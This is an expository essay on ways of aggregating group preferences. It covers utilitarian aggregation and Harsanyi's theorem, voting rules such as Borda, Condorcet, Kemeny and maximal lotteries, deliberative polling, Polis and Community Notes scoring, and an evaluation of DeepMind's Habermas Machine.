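Other defences appeal to impartiality. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that the economist Edi Karni used an impartiality axiom as the basis for comparing people's utilities. Under one such axiom, a group should be indifferent between two options if two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. The axiom is reasonable, but it leads to the 0-to-1 scale only if "equal strength" means an equal share of the distance between a person's worst and best options, which is the point in dispute.

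*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds a new set of axioms for relative utilitarianism and lists six earlier sets. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the rule to people with different beliefs. These results make the rule a natural choice when a group knows nothing about its members except their preferences. In that case, the rule gives everyone the same maximum influence, as one person, one vote does.

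The rule is less attractive when more is known about people's well-being. If the 10 and the 4s in the example measured real well-being on a common scale, X would do more good, and rescaling would pick the wrong option. Someone whose worst option is a mild annoyance would have as much influence as someone whose worst option is ruin.

Another weakness is that the rule violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose someone adds a third option, Z, which Ann values at 0 and Bob and Cem value at −12. Bob's and Cem's scales now run from −12 to 4, so X's rescaled score rises to 0.75 for each of them, while Y's stays at 1. With this smaller gap, X beats Y by 2.5 to 2, so adding an option that nobody prefers to Y has reversed the result.

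*Quantifying Inefficiency* develops a measure that sets each person's scale using only options on the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another. Z is not on the frontier, because Y is better for Bob and Cem and no worse for Ann, so adding Z would not change anyone's scale. Adding an option that is on the frontier can still stretch someone's scale.

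### Which comparisons each rule needs

Adding utilities is one way among others to use comparisons between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, survey which kinds of comparison permit which rules. They ask which changes to the utility numbers would preserve all the meaningful information in them. A rule is legitimate only if those changes never affect its rankings.

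Suppose one option gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people, including Ann, 3 and the other half, including Bob, 1. Three well-known rules compare the options as follows.

| Rule | Equal option | Unequal option | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Comparisons of one person's gains with another's losses |
| Maximin (the utility of the worst-off person) | 2 | 1 | Comparisons of how well off people are |
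| Nash product (utilities multiplied together) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | A meaningful zero for each person |

The two options tie on the sum, while the other two rules rank the equal option higher. Adding 5 to both of Bob's utilities shows what each rule relies on. He then has 7 under the equal option and 6 under the unequal one. The sums are still tied, at 9 each, because Bob's loss from inequality is still 1. But Ann is now worse off than Bob under either option, so maximin switches to the unequal option, which gives her 3 instead of 2. The Nash product also switches, with 18 for the unequal option and 14 for the equal one.

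Multiplying Bob's original utilities by 10 instead gives him 20 under the equal option and 10 under the unequal one. The sum is no longer tied and favours equality by 22 to 13. Maximin again switches to the unequal option. The Nash product still favours equality, by 40 to 30, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same constant.

The Nash product needs no common unit, so it appeals to people who doubt that one person's gains can be compared with another's. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 for bargaining, where zero is what each side would get without an agreement. But someone has to choose the zero, and if they choose the status quo, the rule takes existing inequalities as its starting point.

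Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem for groups of at least three people whose gains and levels of well-being can both be compared. It concerns rules that treat everyone alike, favour any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, disregard people whom a choice does not affect, and avoid an extreme preference for inequality. Only two kinds of rule qualify: those that rank options by total utility whenever the totals differ, and leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the next-worst-off person. Maximin fails because it gives no weight to a gain that goes only to the better off. A further requirement, that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking, eliminates leximin and leaves the sum.

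Both surviving rules have harsh consequences. Under leximin, a million people would be denied a large benefit to spare the worst-off person a slight loss. Under the sum, that person would suffer a terrible loss if the others' small gains added up to more. Rules in between give extra weight to gains for people with low utility, but they require more information, such as a meaningful zero or unit of utility.

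Harsanyi's premises imply that the group should be indifferent in the example with 2 for everyone. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Ann or Bob gets 3, and the other gets 1. Each has an expected utility of 2, so each is indifferent between the toss and the equal option, and by the third premise the group must be indifferent too. But a group that follows maximin or the Nash product ranks the equal option above both possible results of the toss, so expected utility theory requires it to prefer the equal option to the toss. A group that favours equality must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

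Many egalitarians reject the third premise. Everyone may be content with the coin toss beforehand, but they also know that somebody will end up with 1. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that a group should decide as it would with full information, which would include who was going to lose. This reply is strong, since Ann and Bob accept the toss only because they do not know who will lose, and it is not obvious why a group should defer to that ignorance.

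### Utility and welfare

Even someone who accepts all the premises may doubt that the theorem supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries. The holidaymaker who gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75 may like it nearly as much as Cardiff, or may simply dislike gambling.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark made this objection. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, so they are indifferent between a well-being of 4 for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is then the same for "4 for Ann and 4 for Bob" (2 + 2) as for "16 for Ann and 0 for Bob" (4 + 0). A utilitarian would prefer the second option, which contains twice as much well-being. In this case the theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people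 who are worse off.

Weymark added that even summing utilities is partly a matter of notation. If each utility *u* is replaced with *e* to the power *u*, the new numbers represent the same preferences, but the group's ranking now depends on their product instead of the sum of the old ones. The old numbers are convenient in expected utility theory because they can be averaged, but this alone does not make them a measure of welfare. Mongin also noted in 1994 that experiments had mostly found that utilities derived from gambles do not match other measures of how strongly people prefer things.

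Harsanyi's defenders could reply that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being. Utility would then be proportional to well-being, and the two sums would agree. But staking all their well-being on a double-or-nothing coin toss would then be just as good for a person as keeping what they have, which few people believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. If well-being is comparable and the group treats people impartially, Harsanyi's premises imply that everyone should have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out as the symmetrical one. But symmetry is a weak reason to accept such gambles.

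The philosopher Hilary Greaves offers a different defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves argues that before the 1940s "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning. People could say that one life went better than another, but not that the difference was twice as large as another difference. Greaves compares this to asking whether one cubic box is "twice as big" as another, which could refer to its width, the area of a side or its volume. On this view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make "well-being" precise and then proved that utilitarianism in that sense is true, apart from the weights.

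Greaves's argument depends on no other measure of welfare being better established. Alternatives exist, such as counting the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice, but most rest on assumptions at least as doubtful as Harsanyi's. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi was justified in calling his theory "utilitarianism". But defining welfare in terms of gambles does not explain why a group's concern for its worst-off members should depend on how cautious people are about risks in their own lives.

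In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen without redefining welfare. They start with a traditional utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. They then assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking must also follow a weighted sum of the utilities that people's choices between lotteries reveal. Under some technical conditions, both sums can give the same ranking only if the two measures agree for each person, apart from the choice of unit and zero. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that the weights may be unequal.

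Their argument depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries, which fails in the case that worried Sen. In the square-root example, a ranking by total welfare favours "16 and 0", and no extension of that ranking can satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Their result is therefore best read as giving utilitarians a choice. They can accept Harsanyi's premises and hold that people's preferences are neutral about risks to welfare, or they can accept that people may be cautious about those risks and give up one of the premises.

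### Fairness in lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the second premise, that the group's preferences should satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and the group is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob. Expected utility theory then implies that the group is also indifferent between giving the dose to Ann and tossing a coin to decide who gets it, because the average of two equal values is the same value. But the coin toss seems fairer, since it gives Bob a chance. A group that prefers the toss violates lottery independence.

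Diamond's objection is that people should have equal chances, even if the results are unequal, while the egalitarian objection to the third premise is that equal chances do not make up for unequal results.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", that is, from expected utility theory. One reason to agree is that a group with Diamond's preferences can have trouble acting on them. Suppose it tosses the coin and Ann wins. The group ranked simply giving Ann the medicine below tossing a coin, so it seems to have a reason to toss again. It can stop tossing by taking into account that Bob has already had a fair chance, but then it cares about how an outcome came about as well as who gets what.

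Another reply is to include this concern in the description of the outcomes. "Bob misses out after a fair draw" and "Bob misses out because the group chose Ann" become different outcomes, and the first is better. The group can then prefer the coin toss without violating lottery independence. This protects the axiom but creates a problem for the proof, which assumes that any outcome can be a prize in any lottery. "Ann wins a fair draw", for example, cannot be the prize in a lottery that Ann was certain to win.

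## The case for voting on rankings

Voting avoids the need to compare one person's gains with another's losses, which adding up utilities requires. A ballot records which options someone prefers, and every ballot counts the same. People can accept this as a fair division of influence without agreeing on who stands to gain or lose more. A slight preference therefore counts as much as an intense one, but defenders of voting accept this drawback because they don't trust anyone to measure the difference.

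### Two options

The case for voting is strongest when there are only two options. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is then the only rule that meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and a voter switches to it, it wins outright.

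*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) gives a short proof. Suppose three people prefer A and two prefer B, but some rule lets B win or tie. By anonymity and neutrality, the rule must also let A win or tie whenever three people prefer B and two prefer A. Now suppose one of A's supporters switches to B. Three people then prefer B and two prefer A, so A must at least tie. But B was already winning or tied and has gained a vote, so by positive responsiveness B must win outright, a contradiction. With enough switches, the same argument works for a majority of any size. If the votes are equal, anonymity and neutrality require a tie.

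Other familiar rules break one of the conditions. For example, requiring a two-thirds majority for any change violates neutrality because it favours the status quo. The theorem only covers rules that ignore how strongly people feel, so it doesn't show that a group should use such a rule. But a group that does, and wants to treat all people equally and all options equally, has little choice except majority rule.

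### Five voters and three options

There are many ways to extend majority rule to three options, and they can give different results even when there is no cycle. Suppose five people rank A, B and C as follows.

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats B by 3 to 2 and beats C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. All five people prefer B to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes more than a dozen rules, including Borda's, Copeland's and approval voting. Those three and Kemeny's rule work as follows:

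- Borda's rule picks the option with the most support in all the one-to-one contests together. B gets two votes against A and five against C, for a score of 7. A gets three votes in each of its contests, for a score of 6, and C gets 2. These are the same scores as awarding two points for a first place and one for a second. B wins.
- Copeland's rule picks the option with the best record of contests won minus contests lost, regardless of the margins. A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2, so A wins.
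- Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with as many individual preferences between pairs as possible. Five people and three pairs make 15 such preferences. The ranking ABC agrees with 11 of them and BAC with 10, while the other four rankings agree with fewer. The group ranking is ABC.
- Approval voting lets people vote for every option they find acceptable, and picks the one that is acceptable to the most people. The rankings alone don't determine the result. If everyone approves only their favourite, A beats B by 3 to 2. If A's supporters also approve B, B wins by 5 to 3.

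If C withdraws, A wins under Borda's rule by 3 points to 2. So whether A or B wins depends on whether C runs, even though nobody prefers C to B.

### Majority support or broad acceptability

Condorcet's followers regard this as a decisive objection to Borda's rule. Three of the five people would rather have A than B, and if B took office they could vote to replace it with A. No other option could replace A in the same way. They hold that opinions of C should not affect whether the group prefers A to B.

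Condorcet made the point with an election in which 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Borda's rule elects Paul. So does any other scheme that gives more points for a first place than for a second, because Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, while Peter has 31 first places and 39 second places. As Young (1994) recounts in *Optimal Group Decisions*, Condorcet blamed this on points mixing up votes between Peter and Paul with votes between either of them and Jack.

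The mixture also lets whoever writes the list of options influence the result. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of A to the five-voter election, and everyone ranks it just below A. With four options, a first place is worth three points, and A now beats B by 11 points to 9. Adding a copy of C instead would increase B's original lead over A from one point to three. Borda's rule also rewards insincere ballots, since A's three supporters could have elected A in the original election by falsely ranking B last.

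Borda's defenders reply that choosing the Condorcet winner means ignoring most of the evidence. Everyone ranks B first or second, whereas two of the five rank A last. A wins each of its contests by a single vote, while B's win over C is unanimous. If everyone has to live with the result, an option that nobody ranks last may represent the group better than one that a bare majority ranks first.

The mathematician Donald Saari has given the most persuasive argument for this side. Suppose six more people join the five voters, two with the ranking ACB, two with CBA and two with BAC. Each option is first, second and last equally often among the newcomers, so Saari would say that their opinions cancel out. Borda's rule fits this view, since every option gains six points and B still wins. But the newcomers change the Condorcet winner from A to B, which now beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4. A was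 the clear winner among the original five and no worse than tied among the other six, but it loses when the two groups vote together.

Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has this defect in some profiles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With four or more options, every such rule also has profiles in which some people would get a better result by not voting.

Condorcet's side can answer that the six newcomers are not neutral between A and B, since four of them prefer B. Their votes cancel out only if their opinions of C count as evidence about A and B, which is what the two sides disagree about. The same disagreement appears in further theorems. Holliday and Pacuit supplement May's conditions with others that prevent losing candidates from spoiling the election for others and prevent extra votes from hurting the candidate they support. With three options,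 these conditions lead to the rule that picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is always the Condorcet winner if there is one. Maskin's conditions, described earlier, lead to Borda's rule instead.

Rankings don't show whether A's three supporters like B or barely tolerate it, so they don't establish that Borda's rule measures broad acceptability. Approval ballots let voters report directly which options they find acceptable, though people may draw the line in different places. Halpern and colleagues note a classic complaint that Borda's rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Condorcet's objection is most serious when the list of options is arbitrary or easy to pad. The case for Borda's rule is stronger when the list is fixed and a group has to combine the verdicts of several districts or committees.

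In practice, the choice of voting rule may often make no difference. Michael Regenwetter and colleagues analysed ballots from a variety of real elections and found that Borda's rule, Condorcet methods and even simple plurality voting often agreed perfectly.

### Votes as evidence of a correct answer

The dispute changes if one option really is best and votes are evidence about which. Condorcet's jury theorem applies this idea to two options. In an example from Young, 100 people who are each right 60 percent of the time vote for A over B by 55 to 45. This result is about 58 times as probable if A is better, and 55 people were right, as it is if B is better, and 45 were right (0.6/0.4 to the power of 10). Even this modest majority is therefore strong evidence for A. The same reasoning supports weighting votes by accuracy, with someone who is right 90 percent of the time getting about 5.4 times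 the weight of someone who is right 60 percent of the time.

For three or more options, Condorcet looked for the ranking that would make the actual votes most probable. If voters judge every pair of options correctly with the same probability above one half, and all these judgments are independent, that ranking is the one that agrees with the most judgments, which is Kemeny's ranking. In the five-voter example, ABC agrees with 11 judgments and BAC with 10. If voters are right 60 percent of the time, ABC makes the votes 1.5 times as probable as BAC does.

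The most likely ranking doesn't always start with the option most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, pointed out that Borda's rule is sometimes better at finding that option, as the example of the five voters shows. A is best if the true ranking is ABC or ACB, but the votes fit ABC well and ACB badly, because nobody prefers C to B. B is best if the true ranking is BAC or BCA, and the votes fit both fairly well. Suppose all six rankings were equally likely before the vote. If voters are right 55 percent of the time, B has a 44 percent chance of being best and A has a 40 percent chance. If they are right 70 percent of the time, A's chance is 62 percent and B's is 37 percent.

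All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. They also argue that the theorems' other two premises, that voters judge independently and that they do better than chance, are in tension. They therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but keep the more modest one that larger groups are more reliable.

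The argument from accuracy no longer applies when people differ in their values. If 60 percent of people want short answers from a language model and 40 percent want long ones, a large vote will almost certainly favour short answers, but the result only shows which group is larger.

Kemeny's rule can still be defended as a compromise, because its ranking overrules as few individual preferences as possible. Young observes that the search for truth and the search for a compromise can lead to the same method. But the compromise has to be justified as fair, and the rule again ignores how much each preference matters to the person who holds it, because it counts every overruled preference equally.

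### Maximal lotteries

In a Condorcet cycle, every possible winner loses a majority vote to some other option. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 proposed choosing among the options at random, using a method now called a maximal lottery. Kreweras's probabilities depended only on which option wins each majority vote, while the version described here also uses the size of each majority.

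The probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option. The player whose option wins the majority contest between the two collects the margin of victory from the other. When majority preferences form a cycle, always naming the same option is a bad strategy, as it is in rock, paper, scissors. A maximal lottery is a random strategy that at least breaks even on average, whatever the other player does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists.

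Young gives an example of Condorcet's with 60 voters. A gets 33 votes against B's 27, B gets 42 against C's 18, and C gets 35 against A's 25. The margins are 6, 24 and 10.

Against a player who always names A, the lottery gains 10 whenever it produces C and loses 6 whenever it produces B. To break even, it must produce B and C in the ratio 10 to 6. Against a player who always names B, it gains 6 from A and loses 24 from C, so it must produce A and C in the ratio 24 to 6. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 24 to 10 to 6, and the lottery also breaks even against a player who always names C. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two options.

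| Option | Contest it is not in | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B against C | 24 | 60% |
| B | C against A | 10 | 25% |
| C | A against B | 6 | 15% |

A maximal lottery is chosen to be unbeatable, not to favour the option with the most support overall. Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule both put B first, but A beats B, so a lottery that heavily favoured B would lose to A. Only C beats A, and the lottery can give C a low probability because C loses so badly to B.

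If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so in the five-voter example it always picks A. It never picks an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, showed that it also has two properties that no reasonable non-random rule can combine:

- If two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Borda's rule has the equivalent property for single winners.
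- Adding copies of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others, provided that everyone ranks the copies next to each other. Some Condorcet methods, such as ranked pairs, have this property, but Borda's rule does not.

The two groups of five and six voters show how randomness removes the conflict. The group of five chooses A with certainty. The group of six has a balanced cycle, so its maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. Because the groups choose different lotteries, A need not win when they vote together. A non-random rule can only produce a three-way tie in the group of six, which makes A one of that group's winners.

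In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both properties, if the second also covers how the copies share their probability. The proof makes a few mild assumptions, such as that one extra voter can always break a tie. If the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two options equally, there is exactly one maximal lottery. The theorem is a strong argument for maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues point out that the second property only covers exact copies. Adding an option that is very similar to another can still change the lottery.

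Maximal lotteries also give up the single value function. If A, B and C each had a number, a lottery over them would be worth the average of those numbers, so the best single option would always be at least as good as the lottery. But in the 60-voter cycle, each option loses to another, and the maximal lottery is the only choice that nothing beats. A group that uses this method therefore violates expected utility theory, as did the group that preferred to toss a coin for the medicine.

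### Deciding by chance

Brandl and colleagues accept that electing the US president by lottery would be highly controversial, and that many people would see it as a failure of democracy. Cautious voters might prefer a guaranteed compromise to a gamble, especially when a decision is made only once and luck cannot even out over repeated decisions. In the 60-voter example, the lottery picks C 15 percent of the time, although 42 of the 60 voters prefer B.

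One reply is that fairness sometimes requires chance. In the original three-person cycle, no rule can pick a single winner while treating all voters and all options alike, so something else has to break the tie. Maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no clear Condorcet winner, which was true of 16 of the 1,936 elections that Todd and Volić examined. There is also precedent, since ancient Athens chose many of its officials by lot.

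The method is easier to accept for small decisions that recur. Brandl and colleagues suggest using it to choose where coworkers eat lunch each day or which song an internet radio station plays next. The probabilities can also serve as shares of a budget or of time, so nobody has to gamble. Both approaches work well for choices that a group can repeat or divide, but they help little with a single high-stakes decision.

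Language models already choose their words partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it may be unfair to always give the same answer to a controversial question, since any one answer will leave out some relevant considerations. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies the game behind maximal lotteries to whole models. But someone who asks a question once sees only one answer and gains nothing from the different answers other people get.

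Choosing by lottery also gives minorities limited protection. If the five voters faced the same choice every week, the maximal lottery would pick A every time, and the two who rank A last would always lose. Picking a voter at random and following that person's ranking would give B a 40 percent chance. But this method could also select an option that one person ranks first and everyone else ranks last, and it would never select a compromise that everyone ranks second.

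## The case for reaching agreement through deliberation

Adding up utilities and voting on rankings both start from people's existing preferences. Advocates of deliberative democracy think people should first exchange information and reasons, and that a group should count only the preferences that result. Some people form a view of a policy only when a pollster asks for one, and others hold a view that rests on a factual mistake or that they have never had to defend.

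The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the position its best-known form. He held that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion, decided by the better argument rather than by threats or bargaining power. If such a discussion led everyone to rank the options the same way, Borda's and Condorcet's rules would give the same result, and the dispute between their followers would not matter.

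In real discussions, confident and high-status people tend to speak more, and a group small enough to talk may not represent the public. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty using political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", which holds that equal influence, wide participation and careful discussion are hard to combine. Elections offer equal influence and wide participation, while small assemblies offer equal influence and careful discussion but have few seats. Deliberation can also be slow. A public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States took 20 years to produce a widely praised formula.

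### What discussion does to preferences

Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. Organisers survey a representative sample, usually a few hundred people, and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in moderated groups and then answer the same questions again.

Few advocates expect deliberation to produce unanimity. A more modest hope is that it makes preferences more nearly single-peaked, which would protect majority voting from cycles. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) were the first to test this, using data from deliberative polls, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They measured the largest share of participants whose preferences are single-peaked along the same line. In Condorcet's three-person example, that share is two out of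 three.

Preferences don't have to fit perfectly for this to help. Suppose B is the middle of three options and only 10 percent of people rank it last, so the other 90 percent fit the line. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only people with the ranking CAB, who put B last, are on the winning side of both of A's contests. Each of those two majorities is more than half the voters, and they share at most 10 percent, so neither can reach 60 percent. A cycle is therefore still possible, but only if both contests are fairly close.

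After deliberation, preferences were closer to single-peaked. This shift was larger on issues that the public had paid little attention to and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List and colleagues also found that the shift was not just a by-product of people coming to agree about the options. Participants could agree more about what the question was and still disagree about which option was best.

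This is good evidence that discussion can give preferences more structure, but the effect was smallest on prominent issues, where people are likely to have firm views already. The comparison between more and less effective deliberators shows only a correlation, since people who learn a lot at such events may differ from the others in other ways. Cycles also seem to be rare in large elections, so preventing them can be only a small part of the case for deliberation.

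Some philosophers object that agreeing to order the options along a single line is itself a demanding kind of consensus. Suppose a town is divided over a wind farm because some residents care about the cost, some about the landscape and some about the climate. If discussion persuades everyone to treat it as a question of cost, a voting cycle becomes less likely, but the residents who cared about the landscape have given up part of their case before the vote.

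### Support from more than one camp

Another approach looks for statements that opposing camps already accept, without trying to change anyone's opinion. Polis, an online platform that informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, works this way. Participants write short comments and vote on whether they agree with other people's. Software places people who vote alike near each other on a map and then divides them into groups.

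For each comment, Polis estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies these chances together. If *v* members of a group have voted on the comment and *a* of them agree, the estimate for that group is (*a* + 1)/(*v* + 2). With two groups, the score is:

(*a*₁ + 1)/(*v*₁ + 2) × (*a*₂ + 1)/(*v*₂ + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, calls this group-informed consensus. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half before anyone votes and make it less extreme when there are few votes. Suppose 98 people in a large group and 18 in a small one vote on two comments.

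| | Large group | Small group | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment X | 94 agree (0.95) | 1 agrees (0.10) | 82% | 0.095 |
| Comment Y | 69 agree (0.70) | 13 agree (0.70) | 71% | 0.49 |

Comment X has more supporters, but comment Y scores five times as high because both groups like it. Multiplying approval rates resembles the Nash product, with groups in place of people. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding, instead scores a comment by its approval rate in the group that likes it least, which resembles maximin. The two methods can rank comments differently. A comment approved by 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other has a higher product than one approved by 60 percent of each, but a lower minimum.

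A vote from someone in a small group counts for more than a vote from someone in a large one. One more supporter in the small group would raise comment Y's score by 7 percent, while one more in the large group would raise it by 1.4 percent. This protects minorities, but the result then depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose 90 percent of a large group and 40 percent of a small group approve of one comment, while 60 percent of the large group and 70 percent of the small group approve of another. The second comment wins by 0.42 to 0.36. If the software split the large group into two halves with the same opinions, the first would win by 0.32 to 0.25.

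Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, replaces separate groups with a continuous scale. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the system is a model that predicts each rating:

rating = *μ* + *g* + *q* + *v* × *s*

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater is, and *q* is the note's score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *v*, by the note's slant, *s*. The software infers all these numbers by looking for the values that best fit the ratings, without being told the raters' politics. X's system has classed a note as helpful when *q* is above 0.4.

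Suppose the baseline is 0.4, no rater is especially generous, and 90 raters have a viewpoint of 1 while 10 have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Average rating | Slant (*s*) | Score (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Note 1 has the higher average, but its slant explains most of its success with the 90. Note 2 reaches the threshold because people on both sides find it helpful. The real model also penalizes large numbers, which this example leaves out. The penalty is heavier for scores than for slants, so the software attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.

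Both rules give every statement a single number, so they are value functions of a kind. A high number means that both sides of the group's main division support the statement, which may not be what the group as a whole wants most. For factual corrections, agreement between opponents is useful evidence of accuracy, although a true correction can fail because one side refuses to accept it. On questions of value, the statements that everybody accepts may be the ones that nobody needed to discuss. Neither rule helps if no participant has written a statement that both sides can accept.

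### The Habermas Machine

A system from Google DeepMind tries to write that statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine and tested it on small groups, usually of five people. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph with their opinion and usually their reasons.
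2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts a set of candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the candidates. Unlike the reward models in standard RLHF, it makes a separate prediction for each individual.
4. The system holds an internal vote with these predicted rankings. It uses the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
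5. The participants rank the statements that the system returns, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements using the opinions and critiques, and holds another internal vote. The participants rank the results and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The machine therefore changes what people vote on without removing the need for a voting rule. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' success. An earlier version of the system had combined people's predicted utilities, either weighting them equally or counting only those of the most dissatisfied person. They point out that combining utilities requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences and may reward exaggeration.

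The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. One of them, with 439 participants, compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, a randomly chosen member became the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

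The 56 percent is a modest lead over mediators who had some training but were not professionals, and this experiment had no round of critiques. Critiques made a larger difference in the other experiments, where participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might like a statement more because they worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues also had groups compare new statements that used their critiques with new statements that ignored them. The groups ranked the ones that used the critiques higher.

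Discussion with the machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so an 80–20 split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. This score rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

In a control experiment, another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that reading other views was not enough to increase agreement. But the machine may not be essential, since views also seemed to converge in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

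Some of the convergence came from people joining the majority. The side that started with more support gained members in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the smaller side gained members in 20 to 26 percent. Participants reported no change in their view 60 percent of the time and a move towards the group's opinion 30 percent of the time.

To measure how much weight the group statements gave minority opinions, the researchers used software that converts texts into points in space. They placed each opinion and each statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinion best matched the statement. Minorities averaged 29 percent of a group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because the first draft appealed mainly to the majority and so gave the minority more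 to criticise. These weights describe the position a statement took and don't show whether the minority was satisfied with it.

A representative sample of 200 people then used the machine in three weekly online sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of most citizens' assemblies, the participants heard no expert evidence, so the experiment tested the effect of exchanging opinions more than the effect of learning about the issues.

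### Whether consensus is the right aim

The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) describes a newspaper report in which Habermas, after whom the machine is named, argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

The philosopher Alessandro Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions using it to generate consensus. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching a consensus. On this reading, Habermas held that a proper discussion requires some consensus to exist already. Deliberation is valuable because people reason together as free participants, and a system that searches for the text most likely to win approval could produce agreement without that reasoning.

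Other scholars read Habermas differently and criticise him for treating consensus as the natural goal of communication. Whichever reading is correct, an approval rating doesn't show whether people approved a statement because it persuaded them, because it is vague, or because they were tired of arguing. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández also examines the idea of democracy built into the machine.

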